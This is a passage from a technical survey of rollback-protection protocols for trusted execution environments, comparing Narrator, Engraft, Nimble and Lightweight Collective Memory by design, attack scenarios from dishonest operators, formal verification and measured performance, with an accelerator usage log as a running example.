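Niu and colleagues tested Narrator on the four desktop computers they also used for ROTE, with groups of 3 to 11 state enclaves. All the machines were on one local network, and software added delays to imitate longer distances. Round trips took about 1 millisecond in the local setting and 20 milliseconds in the wide-area setting. They didn't implement the blockchain part, so they didn't measure how long initialization takes.

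| Operation | Local, 3 enclaves | Local, 11 enclaves | Wide-area, 3 to 11 enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| State update | 3.87 ms | 5.88 ms | about 44 to 51 ms |
| State read | 1.29 ms | 5.36 ms | about 21 to 26 ms |

The local figures are for application states of 10 kilobytes. The wide-area figures are close to the network delay, which is 40 milliseconds for an update's two rounds and 20 for a read's single round. Groups spread across continents would take longer. Some of the increase between 3 and 11 enclaves may come from running several on each desktop, where they share a processor.

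A second version of Narrator handles more updates per second. It combines requests from different applications into a batch and sends the second message of one update with the first message of the next. Applications usually save only their inputs, and they save a full copy of their state at intervals. With five state enclaves, this version completed 1,730 updates a second in batches of 10 and 5,880 in batches of 60.

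Niu and colleagues describe this as 30 times ROTE's throughput, but their figures give a ratio of about 25. The basic version of Narrator matched ROTE at 231 updates a second, so the entire gain comes from the optimizations. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that batching and periodic saving would work in ROTE too. A machine with a single hourly log would gain almost nothing from these optimizations, because it has no other requests to combine and no next update to carry the second message.

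Narrator's speed advantage over hardware counters also depends on the network. The TPM in these tests took 12.24 milliseconds per update, and Niu and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 97 milliseconds. Narrator was faster than both on a local network, but over a wide-area network its updates took more than three times as long as the tested TPM's. A successor called Narrator-Pro, used in *Chimera*, may narrow the gap because it updates a counter in a single round.

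### Engraft: the same idea inside a replicated service

Narrator protects programs that each run on one machine. Other services run the same program on several machines and keep the copies identical with a consensus protocol such as Raft. In Raft, a leader adds each request to its log and copies it to the other machines. An entry is committed, meaning final, once a majority has it. Each period of leadership has a number, called a term. Every machine saves its current term, its vote in that term and its log to disk, and Raft relies on these files being up to date after a restart.

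Several projects had placed Raft inside enclaves, assuming this would protect it from malicious operators. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Engraft* with a model checker, a program that searches a protocol's possible sequences of events for one that breaks a rule. They tried 17 ways an operator might interfere with files or messages, and the checker found violations for eight. Encryption and authentication prevent five of the eight. The other three are rollbacks of the term, the vote and the log.

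In a group of five nodes, a single restart is enough to roll back the log. Node 1 leads in term 2 and copies a new entry, such as a payment, to nodes 2 and 3. Three of the five nodes now have the entry, so it is committed. The operator of node 1 then restarts it with an older log that lacks the entry. Node 5 stands in the next election. Nodes 2 and 3 refuse to vote for it because their logs are newer, but nodes 1, 4 and 5 form a majority. Node 5 becomes leader in term 3, accepts a different request and overwrites the committed entry on every machine.

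Engraft prevents this with TIKS, a store that the members keep in their enclaves' memory. The full log is too large for TIKS, so it stays on disk, encrypted. The log is a hash chain, and TIKS holds two small files for each member. One contains the member's term and vote, and the other contains the last hash of its log. As in Narrator, the group has 2*f* + 1 members and tolerates no compromised enclave, though up to *f* of the machines may have malicious operators.

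To update a file, a member goes through the same two rounds as in ROTE and needs at least *f* replies in each. After a crash, it collects *f* + 1 copies of the store, takes the highest-index version of each file and writes its own files back through both rounds. It also compares the hash of the log on disk with the one from TIKS to detect an old log.

Interrupted updates can also leave two versions with the same index in Engraft. Narrator may have to halt when this happens, but an Engraft member can recover through the current leader. It waits for a leader whose term is at least as high as any it has seen, adopts that term, records a vote for that leader and copies the leader's log if necessary. The member can recover this way because all members are supposed to have the same log. An accelerator's usage log has no second copy unless another machine stores the entries as well as their hash.

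Narrator's second round prevents the same attack as ROTE's, and Keshavarzi and colleagues object that it can stall an update in the same way. Wang and colleagues have the member retry a failed update, but retrying does not guarantee that the update will ever succeed. Narrator's basic update also depends on members that take part in both rounds.

TIKS slows the service. With five machines spread over three data centers, Wang and colleagues measured 17,369 requests a second with a latency of 106 milliseconds. When they replaced TIKS with simulated counters with no overhead, the service handled 30,179 requests a second with a latency of 42 milliseconds. The number of messages also grows with the square of the group size, so larger groups slow down more.

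*Chimera* reduces this overhead by using trusted counters only for information that changes rarely, such as terms and votes, and rebuilding the log from the other members after a crash. Its tests suggest that protecting every update adds overhead mainly during normal operation. In a group of 21 machines with 5 gigabytes of log data, a member with Engraft-style protection recovered in 6.32 seconds, compared with 6.15 seconds for one with no rollback protection.

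Engraft has no procedure for changing the group's membership. Wang and colleagues warn that adding one would be risky, because a member of the new group might store its files with TIKS nodes that still belong to the old one. *Rollbaccine* (2025), which protects disk storage, deals with outdated groups by keeping a list of the group's configurations in CCF, an external ledger service that itself runs in TEEs. When a node recovers, it first contacts the members of all earlier configurations on the list, so that they stop processing requests before the new group takes over.

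## How does Nimble replace members without reopening the door to rollback?

A group with fixed members, such as ROTE's, gradually loses its tolerance for failures. But replacing members could give a dishonest operator two ways to bring back an old value. A new member starts with an empty memory and must get its values from elsewhere, and the old members may keep answering requests after the new ones have started.

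Angel and colleagues designed Nimble in 2023 to solve this problem. A cloud provider can replace Nimble's whole group at any time. Even if the provider is dishonest, Nimble guarantees linearizability, meaning that every read returns the effect of the last write completed before it began.

### Small trusted nodes and ordinary storage

Nimble's trusted code guarantees only safety. Angel and colleagues leave liveness to ordinary, untrusted software that an honest provider runs for its own benefit.

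The trusted nodes are called endorsers. Each one runs in a TEE and stores the number of entries in every log and the log's tail, which is the latest entry together with the hash of the one before. It keeps both in working memory only. A conventional cloud storage service holds the complete logs. Untrusted programs called coordinators receive requests from clients, write to the storage service and collect signatures from the endorsers. The storage service already puts requests in order and survives crashes, so the endorsers don't need a consensus protocol and never contact one another.

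In the usage-log example, the client is the log enclave on the accelerator. It adds entry 500 as follows.

1. The log enclave signs the entry together with the log's name and the position 500. It sends them to a coordinator with an expected index of 500.
2. The coordinator adds the entry to the log in the storage service and forwards the request to all endorsers.
3. Each endorser checks that its own copy of the log has 499 entries. If so, it updates the tail, raises the count to 500 and signs the result.
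4. The coordinator waits for matching signatures from a majority of the endorsers. These signatures form a receipt, which it saves and returns.
5. The log enclave verifies the receipt and continues.

An endorser that missed earlier entries returns an error with its own count. The coordinator then fetches the missing entries from storage and sends them to the endorser in order.

After a restart, the log enclave sends a read_latest request with a new nonce. Each endorser signs the tail, the count and the nonce, and the coordinator returns the latest entry with a receipt from a majority of endorsers. The enclave also checks its own signature on the entry, because the provider could send its own append requests or replay old ones. The signature covers the entry's position, so an old entry replayed at a new position fails the check.

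ROTE accepts the highest of several different replies, whereas Nimble requires a majority to sign the same tail. On a busy log, endorsers may be at slightly different positions, so a read may not find a majority that agrees. After several failed attempts, the coordinator attaches the read to the next append, and the endorsers carry out both as one operation. A usage log with one writer and an entry every hour would rarely need this step.

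Programs with a lot of data can keep it in any storage service and append only a hash of it to Nimble. They save the data first, with a counter one higher than Nimble's. If a program crashes before the append, its saved counter is exactly one ahead when it restarts, and it completes the append. An accidental power failure therefore doesn't look like an attack, whereas in ROTE it can. The owner of an accelerator could still hide the current hour's activity by cutting the power before the chip appends its entry. If the chip also had to append an entry each time it started, repeated power cuts would at least show up in the log.

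### Why one round of messages is enough

In Nimble, an endorser creates its signing key when it starts and keeps it only in memory. A restart destroys the key, so the endorser can't return to the group under its old identity. ROTE and Narrator instead need a second round of messages to detect members that have restarted.

Suppose e1 and e2 sign entry 500, while e3 still holds entry 499. If the attacker restarts e1, only e2 and e3 can sign, and a majority has to include both. Since e2 holds entry 500, they cannot produce a receipt for entry 499. If the attacker restarts e2 as well, e3 cannot form a majority alone, so the service stops. The same attack would have rolled back a one-round version of ROTE, but here it causes an outage.

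A single round also avoids the stall that Keshavarzi and colleagues identified in two-round updates. The drawback is that every restart, even for routine maintenance, permanently removes a member, so Nimble depends on its replacement procedure much more than ROTE would.

*Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes the same approach to restarts. CCF treats its nodes as temporary, so a restarted node rejoins with a new identity and the service needs no separate rollback protection.

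### Finalize, initialize, activate

The usual ways of changing a group's membership were too slow for Nimble. If the list of members were part of the shared state, the endorsers would have to put requests to all logs in a single order. If each log had its own list, the provider would have to repeat each membership change for every log, and there could be millions.

Nimble instead moves all the logs at once to a completely new set of endorsers. Suppose e4, e5 and e6 are to replace e1, e2 and e3. The coordinator starts the new endorsers, collects their public keys and then goes through three phases.

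1. **Finalize.** The coordinator sends the list of new keys to the old endorsers. Each old endorser signs a statement that contains all its tails and counts, the old list and the new list. It then erases its signing key. The coordinator needs statements from a majority of the old endorsers.
2. **Initialize.** The coordinator gives the new endorsers a set of tails and counts, along with both lists. They accept whatever they receive and sign a statement of it, but they don't serve any requests yet. The coordinator needs statements from a majority of them.
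3. **Activate.** The coordinator shows each new endorser the statements from both earlier phases. The endorser starts work only if a majority of the old list finalized in favor of this new list, a majority of the new list received the same state as it did, and that state follows from the old ones.

For the last check, the coordinator supplies the entries each finalized endorser missed. The new endorser adds them to that endorser's logs and confirms that the result equals its own state. Since the new endorser can only add entries, it cannot accept a state that is behind any of the finalized ones.

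Suppose again that e1 and e2 signed entry 500 and that e3's log ends at entry 499. The provider wants to drop entry 500, so it initializes the new endorsers with the 499-entry log. To activate them, it needs statements from two finalized endorsers, at least one of which must be e1 or e2. That endorser's statement contains a log of 500 entries, and adding entries can't reduce it to 499, so activation fails. If the provider instead initializes the new endorsers with all 500 entries, e3's state also passes once the coordinator supplies the missing entry.

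The provider also cannot create two successor groups. Each would need signed statements from a majority of the old group, and any two majorities share at least one endorser. That endorser would have to sign for both new lists, but an uncompromised endorser finalizes only once and names only one list in its statement.

Erasing the key stops a finalized endorser from signing anything further. It also prevents an attacker who later breaks into the TEE from recovering the key and impersonating the old group. The endorser keeps its final statement in case the coordinator loses its copy. The coordinator saves the result of each phase, and repeating a phase does no harm, so another coordinator can take over if the first one crashes.

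### Reusing an old endorser

The procedure assumes that the old and new sets share no members. Angel and colleagues consider a malicious provider that violates this assumption by replacing {e1, e2, e3} with {e1, e4, e5}, hoping to use e1 in both sets.

Finalizing e1 would make it erase its key, so it could no longer serve in either group. The provider therefore finalizes e2 and e3, a majority of the old group, and activates e4 and e5, a majority of the new one. This leaves e1 running with its key intact.

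Only e1 can still sign in the old group, so that group cannot form a majority. Signatures from e1 can't count toward a majority in the new group either, because every signature covers the signer's own list of current members. The signatures from e4 and e5 cover {e1, e4, e5}, while those from e1 still cover {e1, e2, e3}, so a client will not combine them into one receipt.

The provider has harmed only itself. Its new group nominally has three members, but both e4 and e5 must sign every receipt, so the failure of either one stops the service.

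### One identity for every later group

Nimble uses a fixed identity to rule out a second genuine group, whereas Narrator relies on a blockchain. The identity is the hash of the first endorsers' public keys, and every later group includes it, along with its own list of keys, in what it signs.

A client that was offline during several replacements needs to remember only the identity. It asks the coordinator for the current list and uses remote attestation to confirm that the listed keys belong to genuine endorsers. It then checks that a majority of those endorsers signed the receipt under the identity it knows.

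A provider can still start another group with empty logs, but not under the old identity. An endorser accepts an empty starting state only if the identity is the hash of its group's key list. The new group therefore has a different identity, and a client that has the original identity rejects the new group's receipts.

This works only if everyone knows the right identity, which Angel and colleagues assume is public knowledge. If an owner could give one identity to the accelerator and another to the verifier, or different ones to different accelerators, the logs could again have separate histories. The identity never changes, so designers could build it into the log enclave's code, where remote attestation would reveal a substitution. The verifier would still have to learn it from a source other than the owner, but only once.

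### What the proof covers

Angel and colleagues proved the safety of Nimble's core protocol in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They showed that every step of the detailed protocol matches a step allowed by a simpler specification, using a method that Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues developed for practical distributed systems in *IronFleet*. The original method covered only crashes, so Angel and colleagues had to extend it to coordinators and storage services that return arbitrary answers.

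The Nimble paper defines the core protocol as the version with a fixed set of endorsers. For the replacement procedure, it gives written proof sketches that the new group keeps every entry for which the old group issued a receipt, and that an honest provider can eventually complete the change. These sketches are fairly short and rely on overlapping majorities. The replacement procedure distinguishes Nimble from earlier systems, but it has weaker formal support than the rest of the design. The endorsers run Rust and C++ code, and an error in that code could also break the guarantee without contradicting the proof.

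Wang, Niu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formally Verifying a Rollback-Prevention Protocol for TEEs* that little has been published to explain how the Nimble proof works. They list ROTE, Narrator and TEEMS among the systems with no formal verification. They verified TIKS, the store inside Engraft, with a different tool and explained each step. Their proof covers recovery after a restart, which Nimble avoids, but they had to simplify that recovery to make the proof manageable. For example, a recovering node in their model reads the other nodes' memory directly.

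### How much code clients must trust

Angel and colleagues compared the size of Nimble's trusted code with that of four other systems. One of them, TEEMS, is the metadata service that Dinis and colleagues built for RR. TEEMS keeps the small records that protect data held in separate, untrusted storage.

| System | Lines of trusted code | Can replace members |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 1,100 | no |
| Nimble | 2,300 | yes |
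| Narrator | 5,100 | no |
| TEEMS | 11,000 | no |
| CCF | 55,500 | yes |

Nimble's coordinator adds another 3,564 lines, more than all of Nimble's trusted code, but an error there can only interrupt the service. TEEMS is larger because it runs an entire replication protocol inside the TEE. CCF does that too and also runs its users' programs, so much of the difference in size comes from CCF's wider purpose.

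Angel and colleagues warn that these numbers are only roughly comparable, because the systems use different languages, libraries and coding styles. Nimble's count excludes existing libraries. On AMD processors, the endorser runs inside a protected virtual machine, so clients must also trust that machine's operating system. The Intel SGX version is a separate 559-line program that cannot replace members. The table by Angel and colleagues lists ROTE as unable to readmit a restarted machine. Matetic and colleagues do describe a procedure for this, but Niu and colleagues later found it unsafe.

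### Measured speed

The tests ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with three endorsers in separate availability zones so that the loss of one data center would leave a majority. With AMD endorsers and storage in a single machine's memory, Nimble handled about 50,000 appends or reads a second, a rate limited by the endorsers' cryptographic work. Half of the requests took less than 2.5 milliseconds, and 90 percent took less than 3.2. This was a best case because the storage had no second copy of the logs and would have lost them in a crash.

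Angel and colleagues then used Azure Table, a storage service that keeps copies in several places. Reads were about as fast as before, because the endorsers hold the latest entry themselves. Appends fell to about 2,600 a second, limited by Azure's cap on storage operations per account. They typically took 30 to 40 milliseconds, but some took up to two seconds. A million accelerators that each append one entry an hour would need about 278 appends a second, roughly a tenth of the rate in this test.

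Replacing the endorsers took longer as the number of logs grew. Nimble processes no requests during the change.

| Logs | Median time to replace three endorsers | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.805 s | 176 MB |
| 200,000 | 1.53 s | 338 MB |
| 500,000 | 3.72 s | 882 MB |
| 1,000,000 | 7.14 s | 1.68 GB |

A provider could shorten the pause by dividing the logs among several groups and replacing only the group whose endorser failed. A seven-second pause would hardly matter for a usage log, even if every accelerator had to wait.

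To test Nimble with an existing program, Angel and colleagues adapted the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores large data sets across many machines. This took three person-months and 1,689 lines of code. Their version appended one entry to Nimble for every 100 file operations. Some operations became two to three times slower, but most data-analysis jobs they tested took about as long as before.

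Grouping operations this way leaves the most recent ones open to rollback for tens of milliseconds. *Rollbaccine* repeated the HDFS test with an append for every operation, and throughput dropped below 100 writes a second. Rollbaccine's own system was 208 times faster. Its designers had an interest in the comparison, but Srinath Setty, one of Nimble's designers, reviewed their experiments. The result is also consistent with the earlier measurements. HDFS writes to a single log, where each append must wait for the one before, so at 30 to 40 milliseconds each it can complete only 25 to 33 appends a second. Nimble reaches its higher figures by working on many logs at once, which suits a fleet of accelerators better than a busy file system.

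### Use since publication

Microsoft has published Nimble's code, but no production deployment appears to have been reported. In the instructions from Angel and colleagues, an administrator manually runs a command to add new endorsers after some have failed. In their paper, they expect a full deployment to have a monitoring system that does this automatically. The system in *Confidential Federated Computations* also needs replaceable members, but its designers built rollback protection into their own group of TEEs.

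*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) argues that cloud applications sometimes have good reasons to return to an earlier version, and presents Rebound, a system that permits authorized rollbacks and records them for auditors. In tests on software builds, Rebound added less than a second to simple jobs and less than 5 percent to the running time of complex ones. A usage log doesn't need rollbacks, because if an entry is wrong, the chip can append a correction and leave the original in place.

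### One compromised endorser

Nimble's guarantee depends on TEEs working as intended. Angel and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing, and physical attacks, arguing that cloud customers already accept that risk.

If an attacker obtains one endorser's key, a group of three with a quorum of two is no longer safe. Suppose e1 and e2 sign entry 500 while the provider keeps e3 at entry 100. After the accelerator restarts, the attacker uses e1's key to sign the tail at entry 100, and e3, following the protocol, signs the same tail. The two signatures form a valid receipt for the old file.

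The attacker could also use e1 during a replacement. The provider finalizes e1 and e2 and activates a new group, but the attacker keeps a copy of e1's key. Since e3 was never finalized, e1 and e3 are still a majority of the old group and can keep issuing receipts. Both groups use the same identity, and a client that gets its list of members from the coordinator can't tell which group is current.

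A fourth endorser would help, because any two majorities of four share at least two members. Adding more would not help further, because two majorities are only guaranteed to share one member in a group of odd size and two in a group of even size, however large the group is. To tolerate two compromised endorsers, Nimble would need a quorum larger than a simple majority.

Even this protection fails if the provider can choose the new members freely. An old endorser finalizes in favor of any list it receives, and the published procedure sets no minimum size. A provider that had broken into a single processor could therefore replace a group of any size with one endorser on that processor. Clients could reject short lists, but the provider could fill a longer list with processors it had broken into. If the owner of the accelerators ran Nimble, the verifier would need a further rule on which chips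 may join and how many the group must have.

### Losing the majority

If a network failure cuts off a majority of the endorsers, Nimble stops until they are reachable again. If a majority crash, their keys are lost and the group can never issue another receipt. It also can't be replaced by a new group, because a majority of its endorsers would have to finalize. Prompt replacement and separate locations make such a loss less likely, but Angel and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established procedure for handling it.

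The Nimble paper suggests that customers periodically save the tails of their logs in a place they trust. After a disaster, the provider can offer a more recent snapshot, with receipts showing that the old endorsers signed it. The customer then explicitly asks for a new Nimble group that starts from the snapshot the customer and provider have agreed on. The receipts do not prove that the snapshot is the latest, so some entries may be lost. A customer without snapshots could accept the provider's version, for example after a widely known natural disaster.

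In the cloud, rollback would harm the customer, so it makes sense for the customer to approve the restart. The owner of an accelerator, however, may want to lose entries and could cause the disaster by cutting the power. The verifier would therefore have to approve the restart and keep the snapshots. With daily snapshots, an owner could erase at most about 24 hourly entries by destroying the group. Hourly snapshots would leave the owner very little to gain, but the verifier would then store almost as much information about freshness as the endorsers.

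### Changing the trusted code

During a replacement, each new endorser checks that the old and new members run exactly the same code as it does. This keeps out modified endorsers, but it also rules out security updates.

Angel and colleagues sketch a way around this, in which endorsers no longer require identical code. The provider keeps a record of every replacement, with the signed statements and a copy of the code that the endorsers ran. Customers inspect the changes, check the attestations and decide whether to accept the new group. Inspection is more practical because the trusted code is small, but somebody has to do it after every update.

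Even if an inspection shows that the new code is sound, someone may have exploited a flaw in the old code before the update. An attacker who had taken over a majority of the old endorsers could have made them sign false tails, and the new group would then begin with a false history. Angel and colleagues know of no way to prove that an update came in time. A verifier who learns of a serious flaw would have to compare the logs with earlier snapshots or other evidence before relying on the logs again.

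## Can the parties that rely on a service hold its memory themselves?

ROTE, Narrator and Nimble all keep the latest log position on extra trusted machines, which somebody has to supply, and the group stops if too many of them fail together. But a service's clients, meaning the users' own programs, already know part of its history, because each can remember the last answer it received. Brandenburger and colleagues based Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM) on this idea. It needs only one TEE, and the clients hold the memory that the TEE loses when it restarts.

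The drawback is a weaker guarantee. Nimble's receipts let a program reject stale data as soon as it reads it. LCM cannot stop a restarted TEE from accepting an old file, and detects the rollback only when a client whose operation has disappeared sends another request.

### The client's pair and the TEE's table

In LCM, the TEE runs the whole service, such as a database, and performs the clients' operations one at a time. It numbers each operation and adds it to a hash chain. If *h* is the current hash, *o* the operation, *t* its number and *i* the client that requested it, the new hash is

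*h*′ = hash(*h* ‖ *o* ‖ *t* ‖ *i*),

where ‖ joins the values end to end.

Each client stores the number and hash of its own last operation. Because the hashes form a chain, this pair identifies the whole history up to that point, including the other clients' operations. The TEE keeps a table, *V*, with a row for each client. The row contains the same pair and the number of the last operation whose reply the client has acknowledged.

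1. The client encrypts its request together with its pair and sends them to the server, which forwards them to the TEE.
2. The TEE compares the pair with the client's row in *V*. If they differ, it halts.
3. If they match, the TEE performs the operation, extends the hash chain and updates the row. It also records the client's previous operation as acknowledged, since the client could only have learned that pair from the reply.
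4. The TEE encrypts the service's data and *V*, and the server saves them to disk.
5. The TEE replies with the result, the new number and hash, and the client's previous hash.
6. The client checks that the previous hash is its own, which ties the reply to its request, and stores the new pair.

Earlier protocols of this kind had no TEE, so clients had to check the server's results themselves. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) introduces its file system with a deliberately simple version, in which a client downloads the complete signed history before every operation. LCM's clients rely on the TEE for correct results and only check their place in the history. This adds 45 bytes to a request and 46 to a reply, whatever the size of the operation.

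### A rollback after operation 7

Suppose clients A, B and C take turns. A performs operations 1, 4 and 7, B performs 2 and 5, and C performs 3 and 6. The TEE's table then looks like this:

| Client | Last acknowledged operation | Last operation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | *h*₇ |
| B | 2 | 5 | *h*₅ |
| C | 3 | 6 | *h*₆ |

The server now restarts the TEE and gives it the file saved after operation 6. In that file, A's row ends at operation 4, while the rows for B and C are the same as before. If A sends the next request, its pair is (7, *h*₇) but A's row contains (4, *h*₄), so the TEE halts without performing the requested operation.

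If B sends a request first, its pair matches. The TEE performs the request as a second operation 7, and B accepts the reply. C's next request also succeeds. Neither client sees any sign that A's operation is missing. If that operation was a payment, B and C are now working with balances that omit it.

Even when A returns, B and C may not find out about the rollback. The TEE's alarm has to pass through the server, which can suppress it, restart the TEE and keep serving B and C. A then receives no reply, just as in an ordinary outage. But the server cannot give A a valid answer from a history that leaves out operation 7.

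The server can avoid this silence by running two copies of the TEE. It starts one from the file saved after operation 7 and connects A to it, and starts the other from the file saved after operation 6 and connects B and C to that. Both copies work normally, but the server has to keep A apart from B and C forever. If it forwards a request from A to the second copy, that copy halts because its row for A ends at operation 4. The first copy also halts if it receives a request from B after B has used the second. The server cannot merge the copies either, because their hash chains differ from operation 7 onward.

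### Fork-linearizability

This guarantee is called fork-linearizability. It allows a dishonest server to split the history into branches, but each client must see a linearizable history, and branches that have split can never rejoin. If two clients see the same operation, they must also have seen the same history before it. Cachin, Keidar and Shraer (2011), in *Fail-Aware Untrusted Storage*, express this last condition as

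π_A|*o* = π_B|*o* for every operation *o* that is in both π_A and π_B.

Here π_A is the history seen by A, and π_A|*o* is the part of it up to and including *o*. In the example, A and B share operations 1 to 6. They can't share any later operation, because their histories would have to match up to that point, and they already differ at operation 7. An honest server keeps only one branch, so the clients get ordinary linearizability.

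No protocol can do better unless it has trusted nonvolatile memory or clients can communicate without going through the server. Suppose A performs operation 7 and goes offline, and the server then restores the file from operation 6. B receives exactly the messages it would have received if A had never performed operation 7, so no program B runs can tell the two cases apart. The TEE cannot help, because after a restart it has only the data that the server supplies. Li and colleagues make this argument for fork consistency, an earlier name for the same property, and conclude that a stronger guarantee requires a trusted party to be online.

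Very little contact is enough to expose a fork. For example, A could write a random value to the database, then phone B and ask B to read it. If B finds the value, their histories agree up to that write; otherwise, the server has forked their histories. Brandenburger, Cachin and Knežević (2015) point out in *Don't Trust the Cloud, Verify* that one such check verifies many past operations.

Clients that rarely communicate with one another could use a "time stamp box", which Li and colleagues proposed for SUNDR. This trusted machine updates one file through the ordinary service every five seconds. Clients that see its latest update can have been separated from one another only within the past five seconds. If the box fails, the service continues, but clients lose this assurance.

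Without a TEE, fork-linearizability also means that a client sometimes has to wait for another client to finish its operation, even when the server is honest. *Fork Sequential Consistency is Blocking* (2008) proved that a weaker version of the guarantee has the same problem. In LCM, the TEE finishes each operation by itself, so a client that crashes partway through a request does not hold up the others.

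### When an operation becomes stable

LCM also tells clients how much of the history others have seen. An operation is stable with respect to another client once that client has completed a later operation in the same history. It is stable among a majority when this is true of more than half of the clients, including the one that requested it.

Every reply contains a number *q* such that a majority of clients have seen all operations up to *q*. The TEE calculates *q* from *V* as the highest acknowledged number that more than half of the clients have reached. After operation 7, the acknowledged numbers are 4, 2 and 3. Two of the three clients have reached 3 but only one has reached 4, so *q* = 3.

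The number lags because a client acknowledges a reply only when it sends its next request. If the clients keep taking turns on an honest server, *q* reaches 7 during operation 11, which B performs. A learns this from the reply to operation 13, its second request after operation 7.

If the server separates A from the others, B and C never send another request to A's copy. Their acknowledged numbers there remain 2 and 3, so A keeps receiving *q* = 3 however many operations it performs, and this lack of progress warns A of a fork.

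B and C get no such warning. They are two of the three clients, so *q* keeps rising in their copy without A. They would notice the fork if they tracked the last operation that all three clients had seen, because its number would stall at 1, but LCM's replies contain only the majority figure.

After a fork, each client can continue on only one branch. Majorities of clients overlap just as quorums of nodes do, so new operations can become stable among a majority on at most one branch. A client can therefore wait for the majority figure, *q*, to reach an important operation, such as a large payment, before acting on the result. The server could still hide the payment from a client that had not yet seen it, but that client's later operations would not become stable.

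The number can also stall because a client is inactive. Cachin and colleagues, who used stability in an earlier protocol, give the example of Alice and Bob, who work in Europe while Carlos is asleep in America. Alice sees no recent operations from Carlos and can't tell whether he is offline or the server is hiding his work. Brandenburger and colleagues suggest that clients send dummy operations at regular intervals so that the number keeps increasing. A long stall would then be a good reason to contact the other clients, though a network failure could also cause one.

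### Damage that detection cannot undo

Late detection may be good enough for payments that the parties can reverse. It might also be acceptable to verifiers of an accelerator's usage log, who could act as LCM-style clients. It is much less useful when a rollback reveals a secret.

*Blockchain and Trusted Computing* (Brandenburger, Kapitza and colleagues, 2018) describes a sealed-bid auction that runs in an enclave. The machine's operator submits a bid, has the enclave evaluate the auction and learns whether the bid won. The operator then restores the state from before the bid and tries another amount. If there are a million possible amounts, the operator could find the highest competing bid in about 20 attempts by halving the range each time.

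LCM might never detect this attack. The operator removes only its own trial bids, so the pairs of all the other bidders still match their rows. LCM can detect a rollback only if a client remembers an operation that has disappeared, and only the attacker remembers the trial bids. LCM's design does not cover this attack because it assumes that every client is honest.

The 2018 design prevents the leak with a blockchain whose decisions are final. The enclave evaluates the auction only if the committed ledger records that bidding has closed. The operator can repeat the evaluation but cannot add new bids to it. In tests, the auction ran at 80 to 90 percent of the throughput of a version without SGX.

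Researchers are still developing detection systems for applications in which prevention would be too slow. *HarborMaster* (Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate auditing service to detect rollbacks in clusters of TEEs. The service looks for violations of cause and effect, such as a machine that has acted on a message its sender no longer has a record of sending. Mishra and colleagues report a logging overhead of 8 to 35 percent. As in LCM, other parties' records expose the rollback, but these records come from the machines doing the work rather than their clients.

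### Crashes, migration and changes of membership

An honest server can recover from a crash without an administrator. If a client receives no reply, it resends the request, marked as a retry. If the TEE crashed before saving the operation, the client's pair still matches its row, and the TEE performs the request. If the TEE crashed after the save, the client's row is ahead of its pair. Because the request is marked as a retry, the TEE accepts this mismatch and returns the saved result without performing the operation again.

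This recovery works only if the server forces each save onto the disk before it forwards the reply. Operating systems often hold new data in memory before writing it to disk. If the power fails during that time, the clients' pairs will be newer than the file on the disk, and the TEE will treat an honest server as an attacker.

LCM can also move a service to another machine. The administrator supplies the key that encrypts the service's data, so the data are not tied to one processor. The old TEE checks the new one through remote attestation, sends it the key, stops accepting requests and hands over its state. If the old machine has failed permanently, the administrator must intervene. A malicious server could restart the old copy after the move, but this would create a fork like any other.

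To add a client, the administrator gives it the communication key and tells the TEE to create a row for it. To remove one, the administrator distributes a new key to the remaining clients and then to the TEE.

### Measured speed

Brandenburger and colleagues tested LCM with a key-value store, a simple database that saves and retrieves values by name. The server was a desktop computer with SGX, and a separate virtual machine simulated up to 32 clients. The clients issued equal numbers of reads and writes on 1,000 objects of 100 bytes each. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same store in SGX without LCM.

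With up to 16 operations processed in a batch, LCM reached 0.72 to 0.98 times the throughput of the SGX version. In these tests, the server did not force each save onto the disk, so the results do not include the full slowdown from making saves survive a power failure. A second set of tests forced each save onto the disk.

| Disk writes | LCM without batching | LCM with batching |
|---|---|---|
| Not forced | 0.67 to 0.95 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
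| Forced | 0.69 | 0.71 to 0.75 |

The figures are throughput relative to the SGX version, so LCM with crash recovery reduces throughput by a little under a third. SGX itself also slows the store, to between 0.42 and 0.78 times the speed of an unprotected version when writes are not forced.

The tests also included a store that imitated a hardware counter by pausing for 60 milliseconds per operation, the time Brandenburger and colleagues had measured for Intel's counter on Windows. This store completed 12 operations a second, while LCM with batching completed roughly 1,200 to 25,000, or 96 to 2,063 times as many.

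The store held only about 140 kilobytes of names and values. LCM encrypts and saves the entire state after every operation or batch, so a large database would probably slow down more unless LCM saved only the changes. The prototype used fixed keys and left out remote attestation, though neither should affect speed much once the service is running.

### What the clients must do

LCM's clients must trust one another because they all share one communication key, which also protects the TEE's replies. If any client leaks the key to the server's operator, the operator can read client A's pair and forge a reply that A will accept, without involving the TEE. Each added client increases the risk of a leak.

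The shared key also makes it hard to prove misconduct to an outsider, because any client could have forged the message it presents as evidence. Cachin and colleagues note that a server in their system could sign its replies, leaving evidence that anyone could check. LCM would need a similar change before a client could use a reply to convince a court or regulator.

The clients also have to trust the administrator, who checks the TEE by remote attestation and creates and distributes the keys. An operator can't start a second service from scratch, because a new TEE would have neither key. But a dishonest administrator could set up two services and give the keys for each to different clients, much like the administrator in ROTE.

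Each client must also keep its pair somewhere that the server's operator cannot alter. If A restores an old backup of its own data, its pair no longer matches and the TEE halts, as it would if the server had been rolled back. If the operator controls A's disk as well as the server, it can roll both back to operation 4, and A's pair will still match.

Finally, LCM depends on clients coming back. If A never sends another request, and nobody else had seen operation 7 before the rollback, nobody will notice that it is gone. A service whose customers each connect only once would get almost no protection. Even with regular clients, a rollback can go unnoticed until a client with a record of the missing operations reconnects.

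## How many nodes are needed when nodes can restart and forget?

ROTE's formula allows for compromised nodes and unreachable ones, but a restarted node is neither. Older theory mostly used two fault models. In the crash model, a faulty node stops, and if it returns, it still has everything it saved to disk. In the Byzantine model, a faulty node may send any message, including different answers to different parties.

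A restarted TEE falls between the two. It runs the correct code, so it cannot invent answers as a Byzantine node can. But it has lost its working memory, and the operator may have given it an old file, so it may vote twice on the same question or report a value it had already replaced.

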